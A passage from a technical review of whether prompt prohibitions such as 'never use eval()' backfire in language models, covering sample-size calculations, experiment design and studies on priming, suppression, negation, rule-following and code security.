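$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275), or about 1.7, and the denominator is 0.0025, so the test needs about 680 programs with the rule and 680 without it. Detecting a rise from 68% to 70% would take about 8,400 programs for each prompt.

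Rare patterns also require large samples. If a model uses `eval()` in 1% of programs and the rule raises that to 1.5%, a 50% increase, detecting the change takes about 7,700 programs for each prompt.

### Why 680 runs of one task are not enough

The formula assumes that each program is an independent observation. A researcher could reach 680 by running the calculator task 680 times, but the result would apply only to that task. The rule might have a different effect on a program that has to read a settings file.

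Testing on a single task might be fine for a developer who only wants to know about one calculator. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. The second kind matters only for conclusions that go beyond those questions, and more runs per task can't reduce it.

Treating related questions as independent makes results look much more precise than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the connection between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average.

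The remedy is to treat the task as the unit. For each task, the researcher subtracts the share of programs with `eval()` under no rule from the share under the rule, then averages these differences over all the tasks. This paired comparison also removes a lot of noise, because tasks that invite `eval()` do so under both prompts. With *T* tasks and *K* programs per task under each prompt, the standard error is roughly:

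$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{K}\right)}$$

Suppose the rule's true effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation, τ, of 20 percentage points. With 200 tasks and ten programs for each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of about 5 points, from 10% to 15%. If they divided the 2,000 programs among only 25 tasks, the average rise would have to be nearly 12 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

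Researchers can try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Blain and Noiseux did this, but Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model chooses `eval` 45% of the time at the crucial point in a program, and another token is more probable. At zero temperature, it would never choose `eval` there. If a rule raised the probability to 55%, the model would choose `eval` every time, so a rise of ten points would look like a rise of 100. The test would also miss a rise from 5% to 45%, because `eval` would still not be the most probable token.

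### A rule that should do nothing

Even a real, repeatable rise after adding "never use `eval()`" might have nothing to do with the word `eval`, because any extra sentence might have had the same effect. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on language models, warns that minor changes in wording can drastically alter a model's output.

As a control, researchers should compare the `eval()` rule with an irrelevant rule of the same length and form, such as "never use `hash()`" in tasks that give the model no reason to call `hash()`. If `eval()` becomes more common under both rules, naming `eval()` was not the cause. Researchers should also try several wordings of each rule, in case the result depends on one phrase.

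Selecting tasks by their results can also make a rule seem to backfire, because of regression to the mean. If a model uses `eval()` 10% of the time on each of 100 tasks, and researchers run each task ten times, about 35 tasks will show no `eval()` by luck. If the researchers keep only those tasks and run them again with a rule that has no effect, the rate will return to about 10%, and the rule will appear to have raised it from zero.

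In the experiment with misleading names, Chang and colleagues kept only files that a model had completed safely ten times in a row. When they then gave the variables random names, 11.8% of the programs contained the weakness on average. They attribute this to the disruption of the original names, but some of it could be regression to the mean. A fresh set of runs on the unchanged files would show how much.

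Developers make the opposite selection, because they tend to add a rule just after the model has written something bad, when the next program would probably have been better even without the rule. This will make rules look more effective to them than they are, and could hide a small backfire.

### Designing the experiment

To avoid these errors, researchers could start with 200 tasks where a call to `eval()` would work but a safe solution also exists. They could use one batch of runs to exclude tasks on which the model almost never or almost always uses `eval()`, and then discard that batch and measure the baseline again. Each task would then run under five prompts:

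| Prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No rule | Baseline rate |
| "Never use `eval()`" | The rule under test |
| "Never use `hash()`" | Effect of adding any ban |
| "Older versions of this program used `eval()`" | Effect of the name without a ban |
| "Parse the input with a JSON parser" | Effect of a positive instruction |

The positive instruction has to suit the task and should not recommend `ast.literal_eval()`, because that would put the letters "eval" back into the prompt.

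The researchers should run the prompts in mixed order over the same period and record the exact version of the model. Evertz and colleagues point out that one model name can cover several versions, so an unannounced update between the baseline runs and the rule runs could look like an effect of the rule. For each program, the researchers should record whether it ran, worked and called `eval()`, and whether an attack succeeded.

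Testers also need to check the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks for methods that measure changes in model behaviour. The first compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference is a false alarm. The second introduces a change with a known effect to confirm that the method detects it. For the `eval()` rule, they could compare two batches generated without the rule for the first check, and instruct the model to use `eval()` for the second.

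The same paper fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Suppose the researchers decide that a rise of less than two percentage points doesn't matter. If the 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect then runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1, they can conclude that, on average across tasks like these, the rule doesn't backfire enough to matter. If the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 7, they need more tasks.

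## Why might naming a forbidden thing make a model produce it?

Mentioning `eval()` in a rule may prime a model to use it, while the ban itself suppresses it. A simple way to combine these opposed effects on one probability uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $P_0$ is the probability of `eval` at some point in a program without the rule, and $P_1$ is the probability with it, then

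$$\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

where $a$ is the factor by which priming multiplies the odds and $b$ is the factor by which suppression divides them. The rule backfires only if $a$ is larger than $b$.

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of using eval() without the rule, which is odds of 1 to 9. If naming eval() primes the model and triples the odds, the probability rises to 25%. If the ban also divides the odds by ten, the probability falls to about 3%, so the rule works despite strong priming. If the ban only halves them, the probability is about 14% and the rule backfires. A developer who sees only the final 3% can't tell whether there was any priming, because weaker suppression with no priming would give the same figure.

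Researchers have found components in small language models that make a word more likely because it has already appeared, and others that make it less likely. These components, called attention heads, carry information from earlier words to the position of the next word. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested three small models at successive stages of training, on sentences in which the correct name competes with a repeated name. The models learned to copy the repeated name first, and the heads that suppress it developed later. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When other parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely. It does this in ordinary text, without any instruction to avoid the word, so even a neutral mention of `eval()` could raise or lower the chance that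 a model writes it.

### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of what happens when a prompt bans a named word. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". One version of each prompt asked only for a one-word answer. The other also told the model not to use the natural answer, which it named ("Paris" in this example). Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all.

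Before applying the ban, Rana measured the *semantic pressure* towards the forbidden word, which is the probability that the model gives that word when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v) \times P(\text{the word ends after } v)$$

The sum covers different versions of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with or without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". Semantic pressure is like the baseline rate for a program, but it applies to a single word, and Rana could calculate it from the model's probabilities instead of counting samples.

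The model broke the ban more often when the pressure was higher. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 answers:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The curve gives a violation rate of σ(−2.67), or about 6%, for a word with a pressure of 0.1, and σ(−0.47), or about 39%, for a word with a pressure of 0.9. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

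The ban reduced the model's use of the word from about 90% to 39% in one case and from 10% to 6% in the other. Although the paper is subtitled *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*, it mostly measures non-compliance with a ban that helped. Across all 2,500 prompts, Rana's figures imply an average pressure of about 49% and a violation rate of about 23%.

The curve predicts backfire for words with a pressure below about 6%. But a curve of this shape can never reach zero, and this one gives a 5% violation rate even for a word the model would otherwise never use, so its lower end is poor evidence by itself. The measured changes in probability are more informative.

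### How much did the ban change the probability?

Rana had the software always pick the most probable token, and counted a prompt as a failure if the forbidden word appeared. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed and 1,876 succeeded. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, which is consistent with priming. It had also raised the probability in 13% of the successes, but not by enough to change the answer. In total, the probability rose in about 410 prompts, or 16%.

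In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than ten percentage points, but the model still produced it. In the remaining third, the ban lowered the probability by ten points or less. Weak suppression was therefore more common than priming.

Rana reports the average change separately for failures and successes. These are the figures at the two ends of the scale:

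| Semantic pressure | Outcome | Prompts | Average change in the word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | Down 2 points |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | Up 41 points |
| 0.8 and above | Success | 465 | Down 90 points |
| 0.8 and above | Failure | 438 | Down 19 points |

The rise of 41 points looks like dramatic evidence of backfire. But those 62 prompts are the ones where the forbidden word came out on top, so its probability under the ban had to be high. To find the ban's average effect, we have to put the failures and successes back together. Below 0.2, the average fall in probability was

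$$\frac{942 \times 0.02 - 62 \times 0.41}{1{,}004} \approx -0.007$$

A negative fall is a rise, in this case of about 0.7 percentage points. At 0.8 and above, it was

$$\frac{465 \times 0.90 + 438 \times 0.19}{903} \approx 0.56$$

or a fall of about 56 points. Rana does not report these averages. They are calculations from the paper's rounded figures, and rounding alone could put the small rise anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.2 points.

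Regression to the mean could also explain a rise that small, and Rana did not include an unrelated ban as a control.

The low-pressure result is probably more relevant to `eval()` in current models, at least on tasks where they seldom use it. If it applied to code, a ban would raise the rate of `eval()` use by less than one percentage point on average, and an experiment would need thousands of programs to detect that. On tasks where a model uses `eval()` most of the time, the same data suggest that a ban would prevent much of that use.

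### Where the ban succeeds or fails inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used the logit lens, a technique that estimates which word the model would give if it stopped after a particular layer. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability, with or without the ban. It emerged in layers 22 to 27, where the failures also began to differ from the successes.

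Failures and successes differed most clearly for prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or above. Without the ban, the probability of the word reached about 94% in the prompts that would later fail and 93% in those that would succeed. With the ban, it still reached 86% in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 22%.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, including the ban. A feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. In the last layer, attention pushed against the forbidden word and the feed-forward network pushed towards it. Measured in the model's internal scores, the feed-forward network's push was 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention's push was 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

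These are correlations, so Rana also intervened in the model with *activation patching*. While the model processed a prompt containing the ban, Rana took one layer's internal state at the point where the answer begins and replaced it with the state from the same prompt without the ban. If this changes the probability of the banned word, the original state was carrying some of the ban's effect.

Replacing the model's state in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In prompts where the model obeyed the ban, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 24 points, so the original state had been making the word less likely. In prompts where the model broke the ban, replacing the state after layer 24 lowered the probability by 15 points, so the ban had changed the state in a way that made the word more likely, as the priming account predicts.

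However, the patching results make priming look more common than it was, because Rana used 250 prompts spread evenly over the levels of pressure. This gives the rare low-pressure failures much more weight than they have in the full set. The largest reported change, a rise of 38 points after layer 27, is also weak evidence of where in the model the effect arises, because no layers come after that one and the replacement just restores the answer the model gives without the ban.

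The model gave more attention to the forbidden word, "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. This sign of priming therefore can't explain why some prompts failed.

The first version of the paper classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes. Rana lists this and other errors, including a faulty measure of semantic pressure and patching runs contaminated by earlier ones. Figures quoted from version 1 are therefore unreliable, and Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

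Other research also suggests that models can register a negation and still give the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a word such as "not". The models preferred the correct ending in at least 92% of the sentences without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it. For example, they completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation still shifted the odds towards the correct ending in at least 95% of pairs.

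When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. Late attention had been promoting words associated with the negated idea, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". In Rana's experiment, late attention pushed against the forbidden word, so priming may not always happen in the same part of a model. The tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models complete a negated fact correctly, while Rana tested whether a model obeys a ban.

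Zhou and colleagues found that models handle negation partly by suppressing the negated idea, but more by building a representation of the alternative, such as "solid" or "liquid" for "not gas". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that attention heads that supported the original answer attend less to it once the sentence contains a negation. The alternative to a banned `eval()` may be harder for a model to represent than the alternatives to "gas", because the right replacement for `eval()` depends on the program.

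### The white bear

The idea that a ban can backfire is older than language models. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people not to think of a white bear, and the instruction made the thought more persistent. Psychologists call this *ironic rebound*. One explanation is that people have to keep the forbidden thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) propose a similar account for language models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. To follow "do not mention X", a model has to represent X internally, and that representation may make the model more likely to produce X. They looked for the components responsible in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has more than 1,000 attention heads across 32 layers, by disabling heads one at a time and measuring the effect on the forbidden word.

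About 27% of the attention heads made the word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had very little effect. The early layers mostly suppressed the word. The strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. In this account, the model starts to suppress the word as instructed, and a few heads in the middle layers partly reverse that suppression.

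The results are good evidence that one model contains components with opposing effects, but they don't show that the amplifying heads have the larger effect. Mann and colleagues measured rebound by comparing the forbidden word's probability with its probability after the same instruction and the longest stretch of intervening text. They also ran matching prompts without the instruction, but didn't use them as the baseline for the rebound figures they report. Models often repeat words they have just read, so the word could be more likely soon after the instruction than much later, even if the instruction lowered its probability throughout. That would count as rebound on their measure even though the instruction hadn't backfired.

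The amplifying heads were also in much earlier layers than those where Rana saw failures and successes diverge. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Rana replaced the model's state only at the position where the answer begins and could have missed earlier processing of the ban itself. The two experiments also used different models.

### Bans in longer answers

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on 136 prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", each tried alone and with several additions. With no addition, 10.0% of the answers mentioned the tracked concept, which for the arctic prompt was a white bear. With an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", 12.3% did. With a ban on the concept itself, none did.

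The zero may be weaker evidence than it looks. Ramnauth and Scassellati say they excluded answers containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of the ban. If they also excluded those answers from this count, it had to be zero.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's internal activity. The concept was much easier to detect when the prompt banned it than when the prompt didn't mention it, though generally not as easy as when the prompt asked for it. If the white bear effect fully applied, the concept would have been easiest to detect when banned, but they did not consistently find this. Naming the concept left a trace in the model's internal activity, but the model usually did not write the forbidden word.

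The trace may have influenced the text in other ways. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. On average, answers under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to the plain prompt. A similar drift in code could lead a model to avoid `eval()` but choose `exec()`, which also runs text as code. This is speculation, since the experiment involved descriptions, not programs.

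The party game Taboo is a harder test of a ban, because players have to describe a word without using the words that would help most. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play it with 194 Italian cards. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them and closely related words. When the prompt listed and banned the words, Gemma 3 4B avoided them in 91% of its descriptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 97% with its reasoning on and 72% with it off.

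On average, any priming from the list was much weaker than the suppression. Candussio and colleagues also tried altering Gemma's internal activity to steer it away from the forbidden concepts, without showing it the forbidden words while it wrote its description. With this method, 56% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than when the words were named and banned.

By contrast, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenHermes models, which are open-weight chat models, brought up a topic marginally more often when the prompt told them to avoid it. These models had not yet had the extra training that the paper proposes as a remedy. This is backfire in the strict sense, but the effect was small and the models are now very old.

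### Showing a model vulnerable code

If mentioning something makes a model produce it, showing the model a whole example of vulnerable code might have a stronger effect than naming a function. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such examples in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding that includes some new experiments. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and 200 C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. They showed the models one version, asked for a different function in the same style, and used a language model to judge whether the result had the same type of weakness.

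On average, 48.7% of functions were vulnerable after vulnerable examples, compared with 45.4% after patched ones. The share was higher for all six models, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

The experiment is evidence against strong priming, but it could easily have missed a weak effect. With 200 functions for each version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 14 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Six independent results would all point the same way by chance only once in 32 times, but these results were not independent because the models all saw the same functions. Every model also saw an example before writing code, so the experiment can't show whether a vulnerable example was worse than none.

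A newer experiment, which tested programs with real attacks instead of relying on a model's judgement, did find an effect. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models fill in missing sections of real software projects where there had once been a known vulnerability. For 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. When the researchers added one piece of that code to the prompt, the share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 points, even though the prompt also contained the project code needed for a safe solution. Irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by only 0.6 points.

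Yu and colleagues describe this effect as imitation and treat priming as a separate possibility. The added code came from the project the model was working on, so copying its approach would often be sensible. To estimate how large a priming effect could be, they gave the models security-related code from an unrelated project instead. This changed the share of secure programs by only 0.3 points.

Both experiments presented the vulnerable code in the prompt without any warning, so neither measures the effect of a ban. They are more relevant to rule files that illustrate a prohibition with a sample of bad code, which gives the model something to imitate, than to a rule like "never use `eval()`", which contains only the function's name.

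### Training on code labelled "do not use"

Warnings can fail much more badly in a model's training than in a prompt, because training changes the model itself, while a rule in a prompt affects the model's answers only while the rule is there.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on vulnerable code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then produced vulnerable code in 76.7% of its answers to new requests, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning. When the vulnerable training code had no warnings, the figure was 83.3%.

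The model trained on the warnings also reproduced them in every answer, because fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict each next token in its training examples more accurately. In these examples, vulnerable code followed "DO NOT USE", so the model learned to write the warning and then the code. The training did not penalise it for writing the code that the warning forbade.

The rates of vulnerable code that Enkhbayar reports for the different kinds of training are all consistent with a sample of 30 answers per version of the model. If so, the gap between training on labelled and unlabelled code is only two answers, which is too small to rule out that the warnings helped somewhat. The rise from 5 vulnerable answers to 23 would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

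Training can teach a model forbidden text even when it penalizes the model for producing that text. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed a small model certain passwords only in examples that trained it not to produce them. In one specially designed set-up, the model later guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance.

These are reasons for companies to be careful with examples of bad code in training data, but they don't show that putting "never use `eval()`" in a rule file backfires. A coding tool adds the file to the prompt, which does not retrain the model.

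### From a single word to a function call

Rana's results may not carry over to programs, partly because the forbidden word was usually the right answer. A model that can't say "Paris" has no other good one-word answer for the capital of France, but a programming task can usually be solved correctly without `eval()`, which should make suppression easier. The advantage is smaller when the safe solution is much longer, as with the calculator.

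A program also has many places where the forbidden name could appear. Suppose there are 20 such places for `eval`, each with an independent probability of 1%. The chance of at least one `eval` is then about 18%. If a ban raised the probability at each place to 1.2%, the chance for the whole program would be over 21%, so priming too weak to notice in a one-word answer could matter in a program. But the choices in real code are not independent. Once a model has started to take the sum apart with Python's parser, there is little need for a call to `eval()` a few lines later.

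Rana's model also had to answer immediately, while many coding models reason first. They can use that reasoning to choose a method that follows the rule, and reasoning made gpt-oss-20b much better at Taboo. But a plan that includes "I must not use `eval()`" repeats the name just before the code begins. The Taboo results suggest that reasoning helps more than this repetition hurts, but they come from one model writing short descriptions.

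Rana recorded a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared in an answer, but a program can contain `eval` without calling the function. For example, the safe alternative `ast.literal_eval` contains the word, so if a model has already written `ast.literal_`, priming `eval` would help it finish the safe name.

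## When does backfire appear, and when does it disappear?

A rule backfires when priming outweighs suppression, so backfire should appear under conditions that strengthen priming or weaken suppression. Researchers have studied several possible conditions, including how often the model would use what the rule forbids if there were no rule, its coding habits, and the text between the rule and the answer. Many of their experiments didn't test the model without the rule, so they can show when models disobey more often, but not when a rule is worse than no rule.

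### How often the model would use it anyway

Backfire is most likely when a model rarely uses `eval()` without the rule, because the rule then has few uses to prevent. When the model uses `eval()` often, the rule can prevent more uses but must also overcome a stronger tendency, so the most likely failure is that the model keeps using `eval()` despite the rule.

The word bans Rana tested fit this prediction. Violations may rise slightly at low semantic pressure, and many remain at high pressure. Some of the small rises may be noise. When Rana ran identical prompts in different batches, the probabilities differed by a median of 0.3 percentage points and by 18 points at most.

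A ban can still work very well against something the model does often. In the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, the models used a forbidden word in about half of their descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the ban:

| Model | Used a forbidden word, no ban | Used a forbidden word, with ban | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | about 41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 55.2% | 16.0% | about 6 |
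| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 45.9% | 1.0% | about 80 |

These figures count only exact uses of the forbidden words. The success rates of 91%, 72% and 97% given earlier are stricter, because they also count related words and descriptions that gave away the answer as failures. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how far suppression outweighed any priming. The figure of 80 is very rough because it is based on only two violations.

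Rana's curve implies that a ban divides the odds by only about 5 at a similar baseline of 50%. The models were different, but the gap also fits the earlier point that suppression should be easier when there are good alternatives, because a Taboo player can describe a word in many ways.

Candussio and colleagues also used software to block the forbidden words as the model wrote. With its reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b included the answer word in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.9% when nothing was forbidden and 3.1% with the written ban. No version of the prompt told it to avoid the answer word. Blocking `eval()` in the same way could push a model towards `exec()`. A written rule might partly avoid this if the model understands the rule's purpose.

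The security results at high baselines are mixed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with misleading names, the two largest falls and the largest rise all came in combinations that started at 40% or more.

### Rules that oppose a habit

Two studies of coding rules outside security show that models break a rule more often when it forbids what they usually do, as a ban on `eval()` would for a model that usually solves the task with it. Neither study measures backfire.

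In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Hanzhang Tang of Tencent gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Before the runs, Tang marked two rules in each task as likely to conflict with the models' habits. Across 247 runs, the models broke a rule 47 times out of a possible 1,482, and 46 of those violations involved marked rules. This explains the 9.3-point gap in compliance mentioned earlier.

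Most of the gap comes from one habit in two tasks. Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to the models writing a web component's styling directly into its code, when the rules required a separate file for it. In one of the two tasks, another rule required the whole program to be in a single file, so the model couldn't obey both. Tang attributes only five failures to this conflict, although it applied to every program written for that task.

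A follow-up with Anthropic's Opus is closer to the `eval()` question. It tested eight bans on ordinary Python tools and methods, such as the `logging` module, with nine programs for each ban. Opus obeyed seven of the bans every time but always broke the ban on `urllib`, a standard package for working with the web. It used a lower-level tool for the web connection, as instructed, but still used `urllib.parse` to split up web addresses.

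The nine violations look like non-compliance with one part of a broad ban. Tang suggests that banning a whole package may lead to more mistakes than banning one specific part of it. A rule against `eval()` names a single function, so it may be easier to follow. Tang had no runs without the rule, so the violations are not evidence of backfire.

Tang's checker originally reported 73 broken rules in the main experiment, but corrections removed 26 of them, more than a third. Some of the errors occurred because the checker matched keywords in comments, as a simple search for `eval(` would.

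In a larger study, *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models obeying a rule from models doing what they would have done anyway. They tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, with 256 rules about matters such as code style, workflow and tool use. To find the models' habits, they also ran tasks with individual rules withheld, using nine models, some of which were among the 12. They labelled other rules by judgement.

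Every model did worse on rules that opposed its usual behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed the most rules, followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of those that opposed its usual behaviour. The average gap across the 12 models was 5.8 points. This understates the difference, because rules that opposed usual behaviour supplied about half of the results and so lowered the overall average. On average, models followed about 72% of these rules and about 84% of the others, a gap of about 12 points.

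These figures also suggest that backfire is not the usual result. A rule could be labelled "against habit" if at least five of the nine models broke it without having seen it. Models that did see such rules obeyed them nearly three-quarters of the time. The comparison is loose, because many labels came from judgement and the models differed, but it suggests that rules work, though imperfectly.

*Harness-IF* found that rules that forbade something or set an upper limit were no harder to follow than rules that required an action or set a minimum. Models broke 20.8% of the first group and 23.8% of the second. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for prohibitions, and the two groups contained different rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewording a prohibition as a requirement would change how often models break it.

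The exact percentages depend heavily on an AI judge, which took part in about 87% of the verdicts. A second model rejudged a sample, and the two agreed on only 62% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear answer. However, the gap for rules that go against the model's habits does not seem to come from the judge, because it was larger, at 13.1 points, in the results that software checked without any AI.

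### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning lets a model plan a solution without `eval()`, though, as noted earlier, the plan may repeat the forbidden name.

In the Taboo experiment, the benefit seemed much larger than the risk. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b almost never used a forbidden word. This is a strong case of a prohibition working, even though the prompt listed every forbidden word and the model could repeat them in its reasoning.

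Reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Candussio and colleagues used a repetition penalty only in the runs with reasoning. This setting makes the model less likely to choose words that have already appeared, and common versions also count words in the prompt. If theirs did, it directly discouraged the forbidden words, because the ban listed them. The runs without reasoning were also somewhat artificial, because the researchers forced the model to answer immediately even though it was trained to reason first.

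Models can benefit from a ban or a security instruction without reasoning. Gemma 3 4B followed the Taboo ban well without a separate reasoning stage, and the commercial models tested by Xu and colleagues wrote much safer code when asked to, with their reasoning switched off. In the original BaxBench experiment, however, a security reminder helped only the reasoning models. Reasoning probably makes an `eval()` rule more reliable, but how much is uncertain.

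### Text between the rule and the code

A rule file may come thousands of tokens before the line where the model chooses a function. Both priming and suppression could weaken over that distance. If priming fades faster, the rule will work better later in the session. If suppression fades faster, a rule that helped with the first file could backfire on the tenth.

Mann and colleagues put up to 1,024 tokens of other text between "do not mention X" and the point where they measured the probability of X. This text was related to the topic (such as a sentence about cows and pigs after a ban on mentioning sheep), grammatical filler with little meaning, or a restatement of the surrounding text that didn't name the forbidden word.

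They measured rebound in bits, where each extra bit means that the forbidden word is twice as probable:

$$\text{rebound} = \log_2 P(\text{word after this text}) - \text{average } \log_2 P(\text{word after the longest texts})$$

Across the nine models and all lengths, rebound averaged about 2.7 bits with related text, 2.2 with filler and 1.5 with repetition. These averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each model, which leave out negative values. Repetition produced the least rebound in six of the nine models, but slightly more than related text in two others.

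Related text may make a word more likely whether or not the prompt bans it. A passage about farm animals makes "sheep" more likely, and a file full of code that evaluates formulas could likewise make `eval()` more likely.

According to the abstract, rebound intensifies with longer text, but in the detailed results it fades. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text, rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. The remaining combination had no positive rebound. The measure uses the longest texts as its zero point, so it couldn't have shown strong rebound after them.

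As explained earlier, rebound measured this way is not evidence of backfire. Mann and colleagues also measured only word probabilities and did not check whether the models then wrote the words.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents break prohibitions more often as a conversation goes on, but continue to follow instructions that require them to do something. One possible explanation is that by turn 25, a rule given in turn 2 competes with 23 turns of later text. Another is that when a model follows a requirement, it leaves examples in the conversation that it can copy later, which doesn't happen when it avoids something.

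The paper favours the first explanation, because the decay varied with the model and the length of the conversation, but its experiment couldn't fully separate the two explanations. The second might be less of a problem for `eval()`, because when a model avoids it by using a JSON parser, that code stays in the conversation as an example of the safe approach.

A prohibition whose effect fades during a session may still be better than none. It backfires only if the model uses `eval()` more often than it would have at the same point in the same session without the rule.

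Whether a model follows a rule doesn't depend only on how close the rule is to the answer. In a separate experiment, Huang, Que and colleagues put contradictory style rules in different parts of the prompt and recorded which one the model followed. Across nine older models, rules in the user's request, which came last, were followed no more often than rules in the system prompt or a project file such as CLAUDE.md. The models usually followed rules in any of these three places over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for an agent).

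Repeating the rules closer to the code made no difference in a small test by Tang. One model wrote a design, and Opus then wrote the program from it. Opus followed 94.4% of the rules whether it received the original rules again or only the design. If naming something banned strongly primed the model to use it, repeating the bans should have lowered compliance. But with only about 12 programs in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

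### Wording and tone

A developer can write a ban as a full sentence, a short label or a threat. If the name `eval` causes the priming, the form should matter only insofar as it strengthens or weakens the ban.

The length of a rule's wording had no clear effect in Tang's main experiment. Models followed 97.0% of rules written as full sentences, such as "Do not use Tailwind CSS" (a popular styling library), and 97.2% of rules written as labels, such as "NO TW". The 95% confidence interval for the difference ruled out an effect of three percentage points or more in either direction. This result covers whole sets of rules, most of them easy to follow, so a particular prohibition could still be more sensitive to wording.

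Threats may do some harm. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on coding prompts with different styles of persuasion added. The "pressure" version told the model that it was being watched and would face "very negative consequences" if the work was not of the highest standard. This version did not name any function or weakness to avoid.

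On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, pressuring the model led to less correct code and more low-severity warnings from the security scanner Bandit than a neutral request did. A second version of the prompt, which threatened to review the work afterwards, had similar effects. The increase in warnings was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, as prompt style explained only about 2% of the variation.

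The same styles had no detectable effect on security warnings in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (p = 0.60). This evidence is limited because Deaconu and colleagues counted warnings only in successful fixes. If pressure changed which fixes succeeded, counting this way could hide a real effect on security or create a false one.

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about `eval()`, because Bandit rates a call to it as a medium-severity problem and there were too few medium- and high-severity warnings for a useful comparison. The results are a reason to avoid threats in a rule file, but they don't show that "NEVER use `eval()`" works worse than the same rule in lower case.

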